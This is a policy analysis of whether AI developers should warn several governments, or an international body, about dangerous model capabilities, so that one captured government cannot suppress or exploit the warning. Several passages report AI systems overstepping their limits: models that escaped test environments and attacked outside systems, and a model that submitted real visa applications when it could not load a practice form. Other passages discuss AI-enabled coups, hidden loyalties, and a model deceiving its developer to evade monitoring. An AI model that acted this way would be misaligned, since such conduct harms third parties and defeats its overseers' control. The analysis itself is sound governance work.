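# Notifying Several Governments of Dangerous AI Capabilities as a Safeguard Against One Captured Government

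## What the safeguard is and what a captured government could do with a warning

Companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes discover that a model can do something dangerous before anyone outside the company knows. A common proposal would require the company to report the finding to its own government. Under multi-country notification, the company sends the same warning to authorities in several countries, or to an international body, so that no single government decides alone what to do with it. The extra recipients matter most when the first government would rather suppress the warning or exploit it.

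Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model and finds that the model can break into military communication networks with almost no human help. The law requires the company to report this to its own government and to nobody else, and the company does so within a day. The report reaches a handful of officials around a head of state who expects to lose the next election. They classify it, order the company's staff to keep quiet, and ask for a copy of the model without its safeguards. The company has obeyed the law, but neither the legislature nor the allies whose networks run on the same software have heard of the model.

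The home government is the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters and whose orders the developer must obey. A captured government is one whose leaders use public power to entrench themselves and would suppress or exploit a warning that threatens their hold on power. Capture is hard to recognise from outside because it depends on the leaders' motives, and honest officials also classify information, often for good reasons. A company's compliance lawyer can't be expected to judge whether a government is captured, so a safeguard against capture has to work without anyone first declaring that the government is captured.

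A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not harm has occurred. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system has caused severe harm or come close to it, though the exact definition differs by law. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* recounts that in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library popular with software developers. The attack was an incident, while a test result showing beforehand that the models could mount such an attack would have been evidence of a capability. A duty that covers only incidents starts too late for the company in the hypothetical, which has not had one.

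A notice is a formal report by a developer to a public authority about a dangerous capability or a serious incident. One natural recipient is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its listed tasks include sharing findings with allies. In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to share test datasets and run joint red-team exercises (staged attacks that look for weaknesses), according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

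### How a sole recipient can fail

Experts who design reporting rules tend to pick the home government as the recipient, even when the experts come from several countries. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that arises as AI systems speed up AI research. The recommendation came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and Western organisations co-wrote the paper.

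Their reason is what they call adaptation lag: capabilities may improve faster than safety measures and public institutions can follow. They say society's ability to cope depends on how long it takes, after governments are told of a capability, for it to spread to malicious people. They also warn that governments which recognise a threat late will miss chances for international coordination, but they leave it to each home government to start that coordination. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly calls for mandatory reporting by domestic developers, covering capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. It proposes that governments track AI progress abroad themselves.

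These rules are sensible for a government that wants to prevent harm, but even such a government may fail to act on a notice. Its staff may not understand the test results, or the notice may reach an office with no power to act. *The Closing Window* concedes that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk, so an honest official could read a notice carefully and still do nothing. Clymer and colleagues propose continuous testing of the models that companies use internally, interviews with technical staff, and new legal powers for rapid intervention. These measures would address the problem by making the home government better informed and quicker to act.

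A government can also conceal a notice. Its officials understand the warning but keep it from everyone else who might act on it, such as legislators, allied governments or the owners of vulnerable systems. Or a government can exploit the notice, because its leaders want the capability for themselves and now know that it exists and which company has it. Concealment and exploitation often go together, since a capability for breaking into networks is more useful while the owners of those networks don't know about it.

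The remedies for a government that neglects warnings do little good against a captured one and may do harm. Better technical staff would help its leaders see how they could use the model, and a power of rapid intervention would help them take control of it. A deadline for replying to the developer would change nothing, because the officials have already read the notice and decided what to do. A second recipient helps against concealment if it already has the same information and the leaders cannot silence it. Exploitation is harder to counter, because knowing about it may not be enough. The second recipient must also be able to act, for instance by securing its own networks or warning others, and it must learn of the danger before the home government has gained much of a head start.

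The second recipient does not have to be foreign. It could be a legislative committee or an independent court, and a domestic recipient is probably the simpler choice if the government is only partly captured. But the leaders of the home government may control or intimidate domestic bodies, and they can usually bind them with secrecy laws. A foreign authority is beyond the reach of those laws, but it has its own interests and might conceal or exploit the notice too.

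Exploitation becomes easier still if the government runs AI development itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) covers this arrangement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Technical teams would have to report specified dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders over an emergency channel, which might copy CRITIC, an existing system for urgent intelligence. Team members who disagreed about safety could have a representative argue their case anonymously, in a process that must settle the dispute. These measures are useful protections against negligence, and the last gives a worried engineer some standing, but they still deliver the warning to the people who control the capability.

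### Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of why a government's leaders might want to exploit an AI capability. It starts from the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an order, delay it or tell somebody about it. A later Forethought post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

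Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them alone. Someone could also build systems with hidden loyalties that pass ordinary security tests. The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people hold capabilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking that nobody else can match.

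Exclusive access to powerful AI is the concern most directly relevant to notices. Forethought expects companies to restrict the most powerful capabilities, even among their own employees, because they are dangerous. Heads of state and military leaders could then demand access on grounds of national security, and employees would find it hard to stop them. A head of state with such access could use it to plan election campaigns, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on power while keeping some deniability. Coups often succeed because potential opponents believe they have already lost, and a leader who took control of military communication channels by hacking could create that belief. The people with access might also hide how capable their systems had become. When Forethought's report appeared in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could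 do.

Forethought suggests that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, notifying only the head of state might give an opportunistic leader that chance. The duty to report would then have made matters worse, even though legislators meant it to improve safety and the developer complied in good faith.

The report rests on scenarios and on analogies with past coups. It calls the risk alarmingly high without putting a number on it, and says the risk depends on AI far more capable than what existed at the time of writing, AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. This is enough to show that a captured recipient is a coherent threat worth planning for, but not to estimate how often one would occur. The report also identifies company leaders as the most likely source of secret loyalties. Adding recipients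 does not protect against a chief executive who is plotting, because that executive will not send an honest notice to anybody.

Forethought's later post mentions an American executive order that gives parts of the government access to frontier models (the most capable ones) up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Officials can have good reasons for wanting early access, such as fixing vulnerable systems, so the order is not evidence of capture. But it would let a captured government get a head start without breaking any rule. The same post describes the existing checks as weak: military and intelligence work is often secret, legislatures often lack both access and expertise, and contracts often forbid companies from keeping the data that would show how officials use a model.

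Forethought's main remedy is to spread both information and access. It wants AI companies to share what their systems can do, including systems they use only internally, and to say who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. It argues that publishing everything would be ideal for preventing a seizure of power, but that some details would endanger national security, assist misuse, or expose trade secrets. It considers it essential that information that can't be published still reach a significant number of the company's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

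The report mentions foreign governments, though mostly as a desirable extra. It puts "allied countries" in a second list, alongside academics, civil society and journalists, of groups with whom companies should share information "where possible". The wording is firmer on access to strategic capabilities. If a company does not release these to the public, it should still share them with several parties, including representatives of foreign governments. An appendix adds officials from trusted foreign governments and international organisations to the people who could receive the same level of access as the head of state. The report also suggests that allied nations would ideally help oversee any centralised national project. It does not propose requiring developers to notify several governments at once.

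The firmer wording does not cover the capabilities a captured government might want most. Forethought would not share military capabilities widely, and it would give hacking capabilities first to people who secure critical systems. That caution is reasonable, and it is compatible with telling foreign governments that such a capability exists. Those governments have a direct interest in knowing, since a successful coup in the country with the most advanced AI could, Forethought thinks, ultimately let its leaders take control of the rest of the world.

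### A notice compared with access, weights and publication

A notice about a model might describe what the testers tried, what the model managed to do and what the company has done since. The recipient gets a reason to act and some idea of where to look, but nothing it can run.

Testing access lets outsiders try the model for themselves, while someone who receives only a notice has to take the company's word for it. CEPA reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made agreements with the British institute and given it access to frontier models to evaluate before deployment. Forethought wants independent auditors to have deep access so that they can confirm what the company has told everyone else.

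But access requires continuing cooperation. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes an apparent lapse in that cooperation. Meanwhile, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was just starting to test the earlier Mythos 5 after months of talks. Temporary American export restrictions had previously cut off foreign users of that model. A developer that cannot give foreign testers access to its model could still send them a notice, unless its home government forbids that too.

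Testing before release can also miss the most worrying models. Clymer and colleagues observed in 2025 that the American and British institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track models that companies used internally. The institutes would have missed the model in the hypothetical, because the officials took it over before any release. A duty to send a notice can instead apply as soon as a dangerous capability is discovered.

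A proposal to warn foreign governments does not commit anyone to handing over a model's weights, which is a much bigger step. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and keep improving it. Clymer and colleagues fear the theft of a company's critical software, including weights, for much the same reason, since the thief could build more powerful systems without first assembling a large research staff. A government that received the weights would have the capability itself, and if five governments held copies, the model could leak from any of them.

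Publication reaches everybody, including people who would misuse the information, but it is also the hardest kind of disclosure for a captured government to undo. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues against the opposite extreme, secrecy, because developing AGI in secret makes it more likely that people will lose control of the system and that a few people will concentrate power. A confidential notice to several governments is a compromise that gives up some of the protection of publicity to keep dangerous details from criminals and hostile states.

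A notice can reach foreign governments by different routes. In parallel notification, the developer sends the same notice directly to several authorities at once. In a relay, the developer tells one government, which decides whether to tell others. A hub is an international body that receives notices and passes them to its members. AISI passing a company's warning to allied institutes is a relay, which works only as long as the British government allows it.

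## Proposals for warning several governments or an international body

Most published designs for reporting dangerous capabilities, including those of Clymer and colleagues and *The Closing Window*, send the report to one government. Proposals that involve other countries usually have the first government tell them or add an international body. Writers have paid much less attention to having the developer send the same notice directly to several governments. These designs differ mainly in who could withhold a warning.

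| Design | Who sends the notice | Who receives it | Who could withhold it | Where one government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government | The developer, sometimes an outside researcher | A national agency | The sender or the agency | At the agency |
| Relay | The developer, then its home government | The home government, then governments it chooses | The developer or the home government | Before the home government tells anyone else |
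| Hub that hears from governments | The home government | An international body, then its members | The developer, the home government or the hub | Before the home government files, or by a veto in the hub |
| Hub that hears from developers | The developer | An international body, then its members | The developer or the hub | By a veto, by pressure on staff, or by an order to the developer |
| Parallel notification | The developer | Several governments at once | The developer | By an order or threat to the developer |

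### Reporting to one government

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. A "finder", such as an AI developer or an independent researcher, would report evidence of a dual-use capability, meaning one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also be useful for defence. The report would go to a coordinator, an office inside the US government that Congress would choose. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can address the danger.

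A model's capabilities trigger the scheme, so it would cover a company whose unreleased model can break into military networks. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. In that time, governments could secure vulnerable systems, AI companies could work on countermeasures, and firms that rent out computing power could tighten their security.

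One of their two worked examples starts from a similar discovery. A developer finds an offensive cyber capability in a model before deployment, and the government and the developer use it together to protect critical infrastructure. This would be an excellent result with an honest government. But officials would also be working with a powerful hacking tool before the outside world knows it exists, a head start that a captured government would want.

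*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes several reasons why a finder might not report. If a finder does report, the coordinator judges whether the report is noteworthy, so a head of state who controls the coordinator also controls the warning. O'Brien and colleagues call their system a floor that leaves room for other ways of sharing information, so it wouldn't prevent a developer from telling a foreign authority too. But the paper covers only American companies, law and government, and leaves other jurisdictions for later work.

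Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said independently that existing definitions of dual-use capabilities are too vague. Under a vague reporting duty, some companies would report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator. Others would report too little, for fear that a report might fall outside the law's protections for those who come forward. Adding more recipients would make this worse if each government wrote its own definition, since a company might then have to notify one country but not its neighbour. Governments that want the same warning therefore need to agree first on what triggers it.

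*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar scheme that shares information more widely. Developers would report to government bodies, other developers and independent experts. All three groups would receive information about risks and safeguards, including near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, but only governments would see details of current and planned training runs. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. The scheme is meant to raise awareness of the risks, push developers towards safer practices and let policymakers see problems early enough to respond.

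Kolt and colleagues also say that a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the technical material, and act on it, and that it should be independent, meaning that it has the incentives and motivation to respond systematically and impartially. A captured government lacks this independence. Yet the American recipients they suggest include the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, both of which answer to the president. If a president were the problem, these would be among the worst offices to tell. They do suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of information, which would help if only some agencies had fallen under the leader's control.

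The rival developers on Kolt and colleagues' list may offer more protection than the agencies. The proposal would let every frontier developer take part, and these developers are based in more than one country. A foreign company that joined could learn of a dangerous capability and tell its own government, even if no government had sent a warning abroad. This would be a by-product of a scheme meant to improve safety practice, and a government could end that protection by ordering domestic companies to leave. A rival also has commercial reasons to exaggerate a competitor's problems, so its government would need some way to check its claims.

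### Relays between governments

Much of the groundwork for a relay comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The companies promised to be open about how they manage risks, and to share with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" details too sensitive to publish. This wording allows foreign recipients but doesn't require any.

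Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what companies could tell the public and these trusted actors before a large training run: the start and end dates, the computing power, the training data, the model's expected capabilities, the security measures and the groups who will test the result. The decision to train a model would trigger this disclosure, so a government would hear about the model well before anyone could discover what it can do. Belfield points out that, until recently, a government might first learn about a powerful model from the company's blog post. He wants earlier disclosure to help governments and the public prepare, manage risks and hold companies to what they said.

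Officials can also check some of these details against each other. The length of the run, the computing power and the amount of data should roughly match the capability level that the company predicts. If they don't, officials have a reason to ask questions. Belfield proposes publishing some of this information and sharing the rest only with trusted actors such as the home government.

The published part could help foreign governments even if the home government tells them nothing. Suppose a company announces that training will end in March and that an outside institute will then spend two months testing the model. If nobody has mentioned the model by August, a foreign government knows which company to ask and roughly how capable the model may be. But it doesn't know what the tests found, and the delay may have an innocent explanation.

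*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could grow out of existing ones. Each country would regulate its own developers, who would notify their government before large training runs and later share the results of safety tests. National AI safety institutes would then exchange what they learn. For example, one institute might tell its partners that "Company X" intends to begin training on a certain date. Belfield expects the institutes to at least share test results with partners in confidence.

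Belfield also says companies would probably like this arrangement because they don't want to give the same information to each government separately or repeat tests that produce the same evidence. With a relay, a company files one report and the institutes pass it on. But this makes every foreign government dependent on one institute, which takes instructions from the government that might want the warning suppressed.

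Officials could obstruct the relay without forbidding it, either by delaying it while they "review" the findings or by passing on a summary that leaves out the worst result. The foreign institutes couldn't check the summary against the original findings because they would never have seen them. The agreements between institutes do little to prevent this. In the British-American memorandum that Belfield quotes, the two institutes say they intend to carry out at least one joint test and to explore exchanging staff. This cooperation is useful, but a minister could suspend it fairly easily.

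A deadline would help somewhat. For example, the rules could require the home institute to forward every notice within a day, and the foreign institutes to confirm receipt to the developer. This would deal with slow or indecisive officials, but captured officials would miss the deadline. Without that confirmation, the developer would at least know that the foreign institutes had heard nothing, and a well-designed rule would then require it to contact them directly.

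Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) developed a more formal version in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state to create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would work through an international body to agree on how to register models, what to disclose, how to report incidents, and which capability levels should serve as tripwires that set off a prepared response. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that the signatories feared serious risks could emerge quickly and unexpectedly.

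Under this plan, developers still prove the safety of their systems to their domestic authority, and the international body works mainly with these authorities. If a government controls its own authority, other governments may hear nothing. The Venice statement calls for research on ways to check safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. Such methods would be valuable against a government that lies about a model, but they wouldn't help much if the government never mentioned the model.

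### International bodies and treaties

A hub could avoid depending on the home government by collecting information itself. Belfield's second institution, the International AI Agency, comes close to this. It would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power, by setting safety standards, checking compliance and sharing benefits. Belfield contrasts it with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions. His agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, so it would have a source of information besides the national regulator.

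Belfield wants this monitoring to reassure states that others aren't cheating or cutting corners. It would start with modest steps, such as comparing a company's published safety policy with its commitments and with independent auditors' findings. Later the agency could remotely check how companies use their chips, and eventually it might inspect data centres. One technique he mentions would send coded challenges to random chips to see whether they are busy with an undeclared training run, without showing the auditor what they are computing. Such checks could expose a secret training run, but the agency would still need a notice to learn that a model can break into military networks.

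Belfield's third institution is an agreement under which only countries that follow the agency's rules could import the most advanced AI chips. Access to chips gives countries a reason to join, but this incentive is also a weakness because the agreement builds on existing export controls, which the United States has led. The agreement could work well against a captured government outside the United States. If the captured government were American, the other members would have to rely on their own positions in the chip supply chain for leverage, and the United States might retaliate. The fourth institution, an American-led project with allies to train frontier models jointly, would bring the allies closer to the work but leave the United States in charge.

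Other proposals would more explicitly have an international body collect reports. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* covers an open letter of October 2026 from around 400 scientists in 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The scientists want a body that would set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that they want the body to hear about every containment failure, so that people can learn from it and hold developers accountable. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would also handle incident reports.

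The letter followed incidents in which AI models escaped poorly isolated test environments and broke into outside systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew a similar lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. It cites incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a model to adapt.

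Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Barbados in November 2026, asked states to develop a multilateral framework within a year. He argued that if countries were more open about accidents and close calls, others could learn from them and no country would have to face a known danger alone. His argument concerns sharing lessons after an accident or close call has happened. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to carry the proposal forward.

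Several treaty proposals include related measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would require companies to report harm caused by AI and let ordinary citizens do so too. A Strategic Foresight Group plan, described in Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026), calls for incident reports within 72 hours. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that current efforts are not on track to detect or prevent unacceptably dangerous systems. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a UN-centred system and cites the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent. Its main concerns are fragmented rules and cross-border risks.

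Most of these proposals cover only incidents, so a hub built on them would never hear from the company with the network-breaking model.

### What should make a hub act

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined when an incident should lead to an international response. Their framework applies eight tests to each incident, which determine whether countries coordinate a response, receive an alert, or take no international action. Three kinds of event go straight to coordination even if nobody has been harmed: an AI system helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leaking from the developer, and the developer losing control of a system.

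Gomez and colleagues borrowed this approach from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox. They argue for acting before harm occurs because there may be little time to intervene, the harm may be severe and irreversible, and no single organisation may see both the danger and its consequences. The last reason also supports warning foreign governments, since a developer can't see what is happening in other countries' networks. But offensive hacking ability is not on the list of immediate triggers. Gomez and colleagues also have in mind events that developers observe once people are using a model, so a finding from internal tests might not count.

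When applied to ten incidents, the framework led to coordination in five, alerts in two and no action in three. One of those three was the use of AI for military targeting, which was excluded because the framework keeps the military exemptions in existing rules. Officials in a captured government could therefore easily avoid the reporting rules without breaking them, by taking over the company's model and declaring it a military system. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would close this gap, since it would ideally cover civilian and military models from both companies and governments. States will probably resist including the military systems they value most.

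A hub that receives a notice can forward it automatically or decide case by case whether to forward it. The Venice statement doesn't specify which its international body should do. Deciding case by case lets staff check whether a test result is real, remove details that would help an attacker, and avoid alarming dozens of governments over a mistake.

But a captured government can exploit discretion by disputing the evidence, asking for a few more days, or insisting that the matter is purely one of national security. If the hub decides by consensus, that government can block a decision just by objecting. Majority voting would remove this veto, but it would still take time, and governments friendly to the captured one could vote to delay.

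It would be safer for the hub to forward a short alert automatically, perhaps within an hour, and leave only the technical details to its staff's judgement. It could do this for a small number of agreed triggers, like the three that Gomez and colleagues send straight to coordination, and keep its discretion for everything else. Automatic alerts would cause more false alarms. Every member, including any that would like to have the dangerous capability, would also learn that it exists.

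The same design would fail if the hub depended on one government for money or premises. IDAIS proposes that many governments and philanthropists fund safety research to keep it independent, and this reasoning applies at least as strongly to a hub. For example, a government that pays a third of the budget could threaten to withdraw when the hub receives a notice about that government's country.

A host country also has influence, since it can deny visas to staff or put pressure on those who live there. According to Belfield, the government hosting each AI summit currently provides the summit's secretariat. He suggests a permanent, independent secretariat, mainly for continuity and expertise. For a hub that handles warnings, independence from the host would matter more than those. It would make sense to base the hub in a country without a leading AI developer and to store a copy of every notice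 elsewhere.

### Whether governments would join a hub

The idea of an IAEA for AI has many critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the objection that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that the major states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. Another objection is that software is harder to monitor than uranium. Belfield answers that the finished model may be intangible, but training it takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity. This reply assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling otherwise.

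Governments that agree AI is dangerous could still disagree about warnings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes a UN meeting where the United States participated only at working level and its representative stressed adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A UN body that reflects governments' priorities might therefore focus more on access to computing power than on dangerous capabilities.

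China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and American officials may be reluctant to let sensitive notices go to a body that China helped design. An American absence would be a serious loss for a hub, since many of the leading developers are American. It would have one advantage if the American government were captured, because that government would have no vote in the hub. American developers could still send notices to the hub if American law allowed it, and the members could discuss them without American officials present.

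### Sending the same notice directly

No published proposal appears to make the full case for notifying several governments in parallel as a check on a captured one. Forethought shares the underlying worry but does not go as far as proposing a duty to notify. In 2023 Bengio argued for a multilateral network of laboratories doing defensive research, partly so that the work would not have a single point of failure. The network would spread knowledge and skill across countries, but the plan does not cover reporting.

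Guterres has also said that AI is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He mainly meant power moving from states to a few companies and individuals, but he added that two countries and a small set of companies hold most of the power to turn AI into a weapon, which he called extremely dangerous. Worrying mainly about companies would naturally lead to strengthening governments, which is the wrong remedy when the government itself is captured.

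Someone who wants governments to be prepared can reasonably trust a coordinator to filter reports and give officials a private head start, but someone worried about capture would want several recipients to get the original notice before anyone can filter it. These aims overlap, since a second recipient also helps if the first is merely slow. However, the existing proposals give little guidance on handling a recipient who acts in bad faith.

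In a basic version of parallel notification, the participating governments would agree in advance on a threshold for notification and a list of recipients, such as the developer's home agency and the AI safety institutes of three other countries. When a test result crossed the threshold, the developer would send all of them identical notices at the same time. The recipients would confirm receipt to the developer and to each other.

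Fixing the list of recipients in advance makes the notice routine, because a compliance officer only has to send a form to four addresses. If the officer had to decide that week which foreign governments to notify, the choice would look like an accusation against the home government, and others would have more time to object. Sending every recipient the same text lets them notice if one of them later publishes a softened version.

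Under parallel notification, only the developer could withhold a notice, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to stop the developer. This is the design's main advantage over a relay or a hub with a veto. But it also relies heavily on the company's executives, who may fear bad publicity or depend on government contracts. Parallel notification does nothing if they keep the discovery secret, whether by choice or on the home government's orders.

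Companies would also have to notify several governments, and a home government that might one day be captured may not want to require this. Foreign governments have some leverage through access to their markets. The Venice statement suggests making market access depend on compliance with global safety standards. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued for a similar condition based on the Paris Call for AI Security, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. If several large markets each required a notice from any frontier developer selling there, they would create parallel notification without a new treaty. The duty would have to apply to the whole company, because the most worrying model may be one it does not plan to sell.

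The repeated paperwork Belfield describes is a drawback of this option, but perhaps a small one. He estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the largest companies. With a shared form and a high threshold, each company might send only a few notices a year, though agreeing on the form would take more work than filling it in.

Warning several governments at once would make the response harder to coordinate. If four governments learned on the same morning that a model can break into military networks, one might start quietly repairing its systems while another warned the public, giving criminals a reason to look for the same weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues put a coordinator at the centre of their design partly to protect the period before publication, when defenders can work in private.

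After the developer has notified the governments directly, a hub's staff could check the findings, suggest a publication date and help countries share repairs. The hub would have no power to withhold the notice, because the governments would already have it.

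## Whom AI developers must notify today, and what happened in the 2026 incidents

A developer that works in California and sells its models in Europe would already have to report a severe enough accident caused by one of its models to two authorities. These are Californian officials and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. Each would get the report directly, so neither could keep it from the other. This is as close as current law comes to parallel notification, and it was unplanned, since legislators in each place wanted the information for themselves.

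The overlap covers only a small part of what a developer might discover. Most duties begin after serious harm, and several of the other channels are voluntary or run between governments. The main ones, as of December 2026, are these:

| Duty or channel | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to tell governments outside the EU |
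| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incident; also the release of a model in the EU | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days for an incident, depending on the harm | As under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State officials may tell the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government |
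| California's SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from a model's internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | No duty to tell other governments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same incidents as in California | New York State | 72 hours | No duty to tell other countries |
| Illinois' SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same incidents as in California | Illinois | 72 hours | No duty to tell other countries |
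| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | US federal officials | Immediately | At the federal government's discretion |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Loss of control over an AI agent, or a near miss | Three federal agencies | None that binds | At the agencies' discretion |
| British testing agreements (voluntary) | A new frontier model | AISI | Before deployment | AISI may share findings with allies |
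| US-China channel | "Serious incident", still undefined | The other government | Promptly | The sending government decides what to say |

### European and state law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). An incident is serious if it leads to death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or does serious harm to property.

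The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines in place of "undue delay". Signatories have two days to send a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. Updates and a final report come later, so a company can send the first report before it finishes investigating. The code also calls for a report on each model's risks, with test results, by the time the model goes on the European market. That gives the AI Office evidence about capabilities as well as accidents, but only for models that the company decides to release there.

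California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Two are the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model, both of which count only if somebody dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

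New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027. They use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta say no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

Notifying state officials gives some protection against a captured president, since they don't work for him. A California office that received a notice could tell the state legislature even if the White House wanted it kept quiet. But the law's list of bodies that California may send a report to includes the federal government and no foreign government. Federal secrecy rules might also bind state officials, though they would not bind officials in Brussels.

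### Reporting to Washington

No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills on incident reporting and the oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress, according to an article by Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House has instead demanded reports.

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". Within days, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. UA.News reported in *US requires AI companies to report incidents* that the task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but the article mentioned no penalty and no means of checking compliance.

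*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic itself disclosed. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

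At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. On 17 October, Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said mandatory reporting was still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due at the start of February 2027. Until then, companies face a forceful request from an office that, as Lee and Hedlin note, is not a regulator.

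Clayton is also the director of national intelligence. Intelligence and defence officials understand hacking and can act quickly on a notice, but they serve the president, work largely in secret and have uses for an offensive cyber capability.

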